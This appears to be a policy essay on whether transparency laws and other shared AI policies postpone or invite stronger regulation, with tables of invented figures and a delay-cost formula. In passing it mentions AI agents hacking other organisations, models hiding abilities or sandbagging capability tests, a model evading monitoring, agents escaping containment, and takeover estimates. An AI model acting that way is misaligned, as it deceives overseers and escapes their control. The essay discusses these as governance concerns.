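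Drug regulators also require approval at the point where a company wants to sell to customers. A laboratory can make a new drug without endangering the public, but people with the agent view expect the worst danger from AI to begin inside the company. To address that danger, Congress would have to require approval before training or internal use, and drug law offers little guidance on how to do so. Both drug disasters also left a working government that could learn from them, while people with the agent view mainly fear a first AI disaster too large to leave one.

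People with the product view can draw a different lesson from the same history. The economist Sam Peltzman argued in 1973 that the 1962 law had cut the number of new drugs by more than half and cost patients more than it saved them. Other researchers dispute how much of the decline the law caused. But a similar delay for AI would deprive people of substantial benefits if its dangers turned out to be ordinary ones.

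Two examples cannot show how often disclosure laws grow, and the American AI bills have not followed either pattern closely. Drug law took 32 years to move from labels to a safety review, while federal AI proposals moved from a draft about disclosure to a bill for prior approval in six months. Congress had not yet passed any disclosure law, so the failure of a federal reporting system cannot explain the change. Publicity about AI agents that broke into other organisations' computers is a more likely cause. However, the sponsors' summary of the FRONTIER Act, in a file dated 21 July, already includes the emergency power. OpenAI admitted its part in the Hugging Face attack that day, so the sponsors had probably drafted the power before they knew whose models were responsible.

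## Whether shared policies postpone the disagreement

Legislators can pass a transparency law without deciding whether AI is a product or an agent, which makes the law easier to pass. But someone still has to decide whether to limit AI itself, and they may have less time to do it.

### Agreement without shared reasons

In the 1990s the American legal scholar Cass Sunstein observed that judges and legislators often agree on a result while disagreeing about the theory behind it, which he called an incompletely theorised agreement. One of his examples is the protection of endangered species. Some people think humans have a duty to nature, others want stable ecosystems, and others hope an obscure plant will yield a medicine, but they can all vote for the same law. The philosopher Jacques Maritain reported something similar from the talks that preceded the Universal Declaration of Human Rights,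 where people with violently opposed ideologies accepted a list of rights on condition that nobody asked them why.

Stix and Maas proposed the same method for AI policy in *Bridging the Gap* (2021). The main division at the time was between researchers who worried about near-term harms, such as biased algorithms, and those who worried about much more advanced AI. Stix and Maas think the method suits disputes that nobody is likely to resolve soon, or that people lack the time to argue through, when both sides share an urgent practical problem. The dispute between the product view and the agent view fits this description well.

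Stix and Maas expect agreements on shared policies to give experts more influence, because policymakers tend to treat a divided field as a collection of interest groups. In the early 2000s, a public quarrel about nanotechnology reduced many uncertain questions to two irreconcilable positions. By contrast, the scientists who opposed missile defences in the 1950s and 1960s kept to concrete goals and helped prepare the 1972 treaty limiting those defences. Stix and Maas also hope that such rules will last longer, because the rules do not depend on further progress in AI and would not become obsolete if it came. The American transparency laws only partly support this hope, since their computing threshold already misses some of the best models.

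An agreement without shared reasons can collapse suddenly, because the parties have never worked out its limits. For example, both teams behind the joint essay want audits during training, but if an audit found that a model was hiding its abilities, one team might ask for a repair and the other for a halt. The parties may also agree only on a vague principle, such as "responsible AI", which commits nobody to anything. Stix and Maas call the method a "stopgap" and warn that a quick agreement on one policy can cut short a conversation that would have led both sides to a better policy.

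### The charge that the measures come too late

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, made a version of this complaint in *Policy on the AI Exponential* in June 2026. He writes that safety advocates, including his own company, had concentrated on measures that keep options open or give early information, such as transparency laws and data on jobs, but he now says these "are not enough".

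He doesn't consider them a mistake. In 2023 and 2024 nobody knew exactly what form the risks would take, so detailed rules might have created paperwork and missed the real dangers. Transparency was supposed to produce the evidence for better rules, and the hacking skills of Claude Mythos Preview convinced him that this evidence now existed. He wants mandatory outside tests for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. Under his proposal, the government could block or reverse the release of a model that posed unacceptable risks, much as aviation regulators can ground an aircraft. He would keep stricter rules, like those for nuclear materials, for a later stage.

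On this account, delay worked only for a while. Amodei fears that governments' first steps are already at least a year behind the technology. His company's lobbying may not match the essay, if Hashim is right that its leaked federal proposal was weak.

Others thought Amodei had waited too long. In an earlier essay, he had recommended starting with transparency to address loss of control, and estimated that powerful AI was one or two years away. Transformer's *Dario Amodei's warnings don't add up* calls this gradual approach "dangerously naive" given his own timeline, because governments move slowly.

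The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, is a scenario of what the team thinks should happen. In the scenario, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice* describes the plan as an arms control deal, in which the two countries jointly regulate frontier AI so that neither has to fear the other will cut corners. Kokotajlo told Axios that companies should be open about "everything but the model weights", which goes far beyond any current transparency law.

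Even this slow future would be very strange by the standards of the product view. According to *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, the economy roughly doubles every year in the scenario, and only 8% of Americans do paid work by the mid-2030s. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) asks whether people with smaller proposals have any end state in mind. Supporters of the shared measures have no common end state, and they probably couldn't have agreed on the measures if they had tried to choose one first.

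Researchers also disagree about how much evidence governments need before they act. In 2024 seventeen researchers, including Bommasani and Narayanan, called for "evidence-based" AI policy, in which risks would have to meet a high standard of evidence before governments adopted policies that committed them heavily. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) replied in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* that such demands can become a reason never to act. Tobacco and fossil fuel companies had delayed regulation for years by calling for more research, and a former head of research at a tobacco company later described the demand for scientific proof as "always a formula for inaction and delay".

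Casper and colleagues also argue that the existing evidence is biased. Companies choose what to disclose. When Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened users in 2023, for instance, the company fixed it but never published a report on what went wrong. Lawyers advise companies not to put dangers in writing, because a court may later read the document. And there is no data on an unprecedented disaster until it happens.

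The two groups are closer than this exchange suggests. Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do with AI, from process regulation, which governs how they do it. They accept that ignorance can be a legitimate reason to postpone a ban, but consider it a reason to adopt reporting rules sooner. Their fifteen recommended policies include incident reports, whistleblower protection and public institutes that evaluate models, so they are criticising people who would delay the shared measures, not the measures themselves. But once companies file reports, opponents of stronger rules could use the same tactic again by asking for another year of reports first.

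### The charge that the measures lead to heavy regulation

Critics on the other side fear that the shared measures will lead to licensing, because a company that registers its models, reports on them and admits inspectors has already accepted much of what a licensing system requires. Winter and Bullock describe this as a worry that regulators who are given hammers will "hallucinate nails". They reply that an unprepared government would be worse for industry, because it would regulate late, harshly and badly.

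Casper and colleagues answer the same objection differently. They argue that if reporting rules lead to stronger rules, it will be because the information persuaded policymakers. This is a good answer if officials weigh the reports fairly, but it is less reassuring to someone who expects an agency to look for reasons to grow.

The libertarian Cato Institute is more moderate than this charge might suggest. Londono (2026), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain in Senator Cantwell’s Frontier AI*, writes that a federal framework could benefit consumers and industry, but only if it overrides state laws, preventing a costly patchwork. That condition would also remove one way for light rules to become heavy, since states could no longer add their own requirements. After the November elections, Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, warned that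 there was an appetite for "heavy-handed AI regulation" among members of the new Congress. He thinks the threat of a presidential veto gives them a reason to accept lighter rules.

People who worry that disclosure is a first step toward policies they oppose can cite some of its supporters. On 10 November 2026 the AI Futures Project proposed that companies disclose, with verification, how they divide their computing power between uses, and called this "a promising first step toward pacing the frontier". Someone who wants disclosure but opposes any slowdown has reason to look closely at that proposal.

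People who complain of postponement and people who fear a first step make opposite predictions. For a particular strong rule, such as requiring a licence to train frontier models, the first group thinks a shared measure lowers the chance that the rule will exist by a given date, and the second thinks it raises the chance. At most one group can be right about the same measure, rule, date and political conditions.

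They can both be right if the conditions differ. The table uses invented figures.

| Chance that a licensing law exists | By 2028 | By 2032 |
|---|---|---|
| Without a transparency law | 10% | 30% |
| With a transparency law | 5% | 50% |

Here the law delays licensing at first and makes it more likely later. Someone who expects the greatest danger before 2028 can reasonably object to the delay, and a company planning decades ahead can reasonably fear that the law is a first step toward licensing. The effect also depends on which later policy is being considered, since a transparency law might make approval before release more likely and an international pause less likely. American drug labels and the Toxics Release Inventory show that disclosure laws sometimes lead to stricter rules and sometimes don't.

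### Replies from people who would keep options open

The research organisation RAND has looked for common ground elsewhere. In *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates*, Predd, Baker and colleagues (2026) argue that humanity needs two things to benefit from AI. The first is a way for humans and AI to coexist in which people keep meaningful control over their own future. The second is a global security architecture stable enough to give competing countries the chance to build that coexistence. Fudan University's editors emphasise the report's concern with optionality, the idea that humanity should keep the power to choose its own direction.

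These aims don't depend on a forecast, so people with either view could accept them, but the aims are very broad. A supporter of open models and a supporter of a treaty against training new ones could both say they were protecting human control, which is the kind of vague agreement Stix and Maas warn about. A RAND commentary also weakens the case for waiting. It argues that nuclear strategists had time to adapt to their new weapons, and that governments will have less time with AGI.

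Narayanan and Kapoor reply that governments should stay ready to change course. OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* similarly argues that democratic governments should first watch how AI develops and then judge whether "changing risk profiles warrant additional domestic safeguards". Winter and Bullock also accept that preparation will no longer be enough if transformative AI is imminent and serious dangers are appearing.

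This advice is sensible, but it leaves out the hardest part, which is noticing that AI has changed course while there is still time to respond. If a government misjudged either the change or the time it had left, its readiness would be of little use.

### A test for harmful delay

Delay can be worth its cost if the government learns something useful in the meantime. More exactly, it pays if

*V* × *T* × *A* > *C*

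where *V* is the value of the information the government expects to gain, *T* is the chance that it arrives in time, *A* is the chance that someone acts on it if it does, and *C* is the cost of waiting. The cost includes any harm that an earlier rule would have prevented.

Suppose the information is worth 5.2 units, the value of the imperfect warning sign in the earlier invented example. If it has a 50% chance of arriving in time and a 40% chance of leading to action, the expected gain is 5.2 × 0.5 × 0.4, or about 1.0. Waiting is worthwhile if the expected harm from delay is smaller than this gain. Timing and politics remove most of the potential value, even though the sign is fairly reliable.

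The camps disagree mainly about *T* and *C*. On the product view, *T* is high because most evidence will arrive in time, and *C* is low because waiting does little harm. On the autonomous-agent view, *T* can be close to zero and *C* very large. The AI Futures Project's November update put the intelligence explosion in 2027, which leaves almost no time for useful evidence to arrive if collecting it and turning it into law takes two years. For the sake of example, the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* puts the chance of an irreversible AI takeover at 75% if development runs at full speed and at around 40% under a good system of risk limits. On those figures, a government that waited too long to introduce the limits would lose a reduction in risk of about 35 percentage points.

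The American record of political action on AI is mixed so far. In September 2026, according to NPR's *Congress is under pressure to act on AI* (2026), House Speaker Mike Johnson said that AI companies could slow down on their own if they wanted to, and that a moratorium would give up America's lead over China. The Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries, wanted Congress to act immediately. The same evidence could therefore lead to a law or to nothing, depending on who controls the agenda.

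The test must also compare each measure with what would realistically have happened without it. A transparency law has not delayed a stronger rule if Congress would not have passed one, however dangerous AI may be. The five measures differ a good deal in this respect.

**Whistleblower protection** is the shared policy least likely to displace a limit on AI, because it takes little of a legislature's time and few people would mistake it for such a limit. An employee's warning can also arrive long before an official report. But the official who receives the warning may have no power over the model.

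**Government testing capacity** passes for almost the opposite reason. It is slow and expensive to build, but stronger rules depend on it. Amodei's mandatory tests and the AI Futures Project's limits on development both need skilled evaluators or inspectors, so a government that hires them now will have less to do later. The measure would do harm if ministers treated a voluntary test as proof of safety and lost interest in stronger rules.

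**Incident reporting** has a better chance of leading to action, since legislators respond more readily to real events than to forecasts. The problem is that reporting rules can take years to settle. The Institute for Security and Technology points out that four years after Congress passed a law on cyber incidents in critical infrastructure, the definition of a reportable incident was still not settled. Late reports are still useful on the product view, but much less so on the agent view.

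**Transparency requirements** give a more mixed result. Reports on released models usually arrive in time to help people use those models more safely. A quarterly summary of internal risks, however, may be out of date when it arrives, and the state officials who read it have little power to stop a model. Transparency requirements are also the easiest of the five measures for politicians to present as having dealt with AI. They pass comfortably on the product view, but on the agent view they probably fail on their own if they do take the place of a stronger rule.

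**Better measurement** could produce the most valuable information, because it might show which view is closer to the truth. But companies hold most of the data, and each side can explain many results in its own way. Collecting the data does not itself delay other policies. It does harm only if a government refuses to do anything else until the results are conclusive, a practice that Casper and colleagues criticise.

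### Triggers agreed in advance

A trigger is a rule of the form "if this is observed, then do that", like the conditional rules that Winter and Bullock recommend. Legislators argue about the response beforehand, so when the event happens, officials only have to establish that it has happened. This makes action faster and more likely. If *T* rose from 0.5 to 0.7 and *A* from 0.4 to 0.8, the expected gain in the earlier calculation would rise from about 1.0 to 2.9, and waiting would be worthwhile for losses nearly three times as large.

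A trigger also partly answers both people who fear postponement and people who fear a first step, because it is a promise to act if the evidence appears and not before. The table gives an invented example for each measure.

| Measure | If this happens | Then this follows | What improves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency requirements | A company reports that an internal model evaded its monitoring | An outside auditor gets access within two weeks | Action |
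| Incident reporting | Agents escape containment twice in six months at one company | Similar tests stop until an inspector approves the new safeguards | Action and timing |
| Whistleblower protection | Two employees independently report the same serious danger | Officials must investigate and reply within 30 days | Action |
| Government testing | A model passes a set level of skill at attacking infrastructure | Defenders get access before the public does | Timing |
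| Better measurement | AI progress at several companies reaches four times its earlier pace | Quarterly reports become monthly and cover all internal models | Timing |

Most of these responses only produce more information or a short delay, and both sides could accept them fairly easily. A pause in development would be much harder for them to accept.

Governments sometimes take drastic steps without an agreed trigger. *What Humanity Needs To Flourish In The Next Decade*, published in Noema, reports that in 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals, including the company's own employees, from its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Within hours the company had disabled both models for every customer. None of the state transparency laws specifies an ability that should lead to such an order. Without an agreed trigger, governments may therefore decide in a hurry, which neither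 side has much reason to want.

The AI Futures Project is confident that governments should slow frontier development sharply at about the point of the "Automated Coder", when companies would rather dismiss all their human software engineers than stop using AI. Team members' median dates for this range from 2027 to 2030. Some think slowing down sharply before then would clearly be good, while others think it would make little difference or help slightly. All of them support starting trials of milder limits now.

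The team also explains why waiting for the trigger might fail. A government could change its mind, or AI could pass more dangerous milestones before people agreed that it had reached this one. The definition makes such a delay likely because it depends on what companies would do in a situation they may never face. Even a company's own threshold can be hard to apply, as METR's doubts about Anthropic's showed.

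Companies would also have an incentive to keep their scores below the trigger, for instance by training a model to do badly on tests of its ability to do AI research. The AI Futures Project thinks auditors could detect this if they trained the model on such tasks themselves and reviewed the company's records. Such an audit would require much more access than any of the American state laws provides.

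A deeper problem is that people with different expectations disagree about how sensitive a trigger should be. An early trigger gives more warning but is more often wrong. The figures in the first two rows of the next table are invented, and the rest are calculated from them.

| | Early trigger | Late trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that it goes off if the agent view is right | 90% | 50% |
| Chance that it goes off if the product view is right | 40% | 5% |
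| Share of alarms that are false, for someone who gives the agent view a 10% chance | 80% | 47% |
| Share of alarms that are false, for someone who gives it a 60% chance | 23% | 6% |

The person who gives the agent view a 10% chance expects four out of five early alarms to be false, and will probably insist on the late trigger. The other person expects fewer than one in four to be false, and will point out that the late trigger misses half of the cases in which the danger is real. They can agree about how well each trigger works and still choose differently. Better tests could make the early trigger more accurate, but the two people would still disagree about how bad each kind of mistake is.

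They also disagree about what should follow. The AI Futures Project's options include making companies use at least 70% of their computing power to serve outside customers and 25% for safety research, mostly with published results. This would leave 5% for making models more capable. Narayanan and Kapoor would more likely respond to the same evidence by strengthening hospitals, software and other possible targets. An American pause could probably not last much longer than a year, because the AI Futures Project estimates that China would catch up in about that time if American companies stopped.

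One of the team's ideas is that companies could use a model for AI research only if it had finished training at least nine months earlier, which avoids the need to agree on a trigger. The faster AI improves, the more the rule restricts. If the length of task that models can complete doubles every four months, as METR has found, a nine-month-old model can handle tasks only about a fifth as long as the newest one can. If it doubles every two years, the older model can handle tasks more than three quarters as long.

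The team thinks that people who doubt rapid recursive self-improvement might accept this rule because they would expect it to have little effect. They might also reason that if slow adoption limits AI's benefits, society would lose little from somewhat slower progress at the frontier. But the rule would already be expensive for companies at the current pace, and auditors would have to decide which uses of a model count as AI research, such as whether a researcher breaks the rule by asking a new model to explain an old piece of code.
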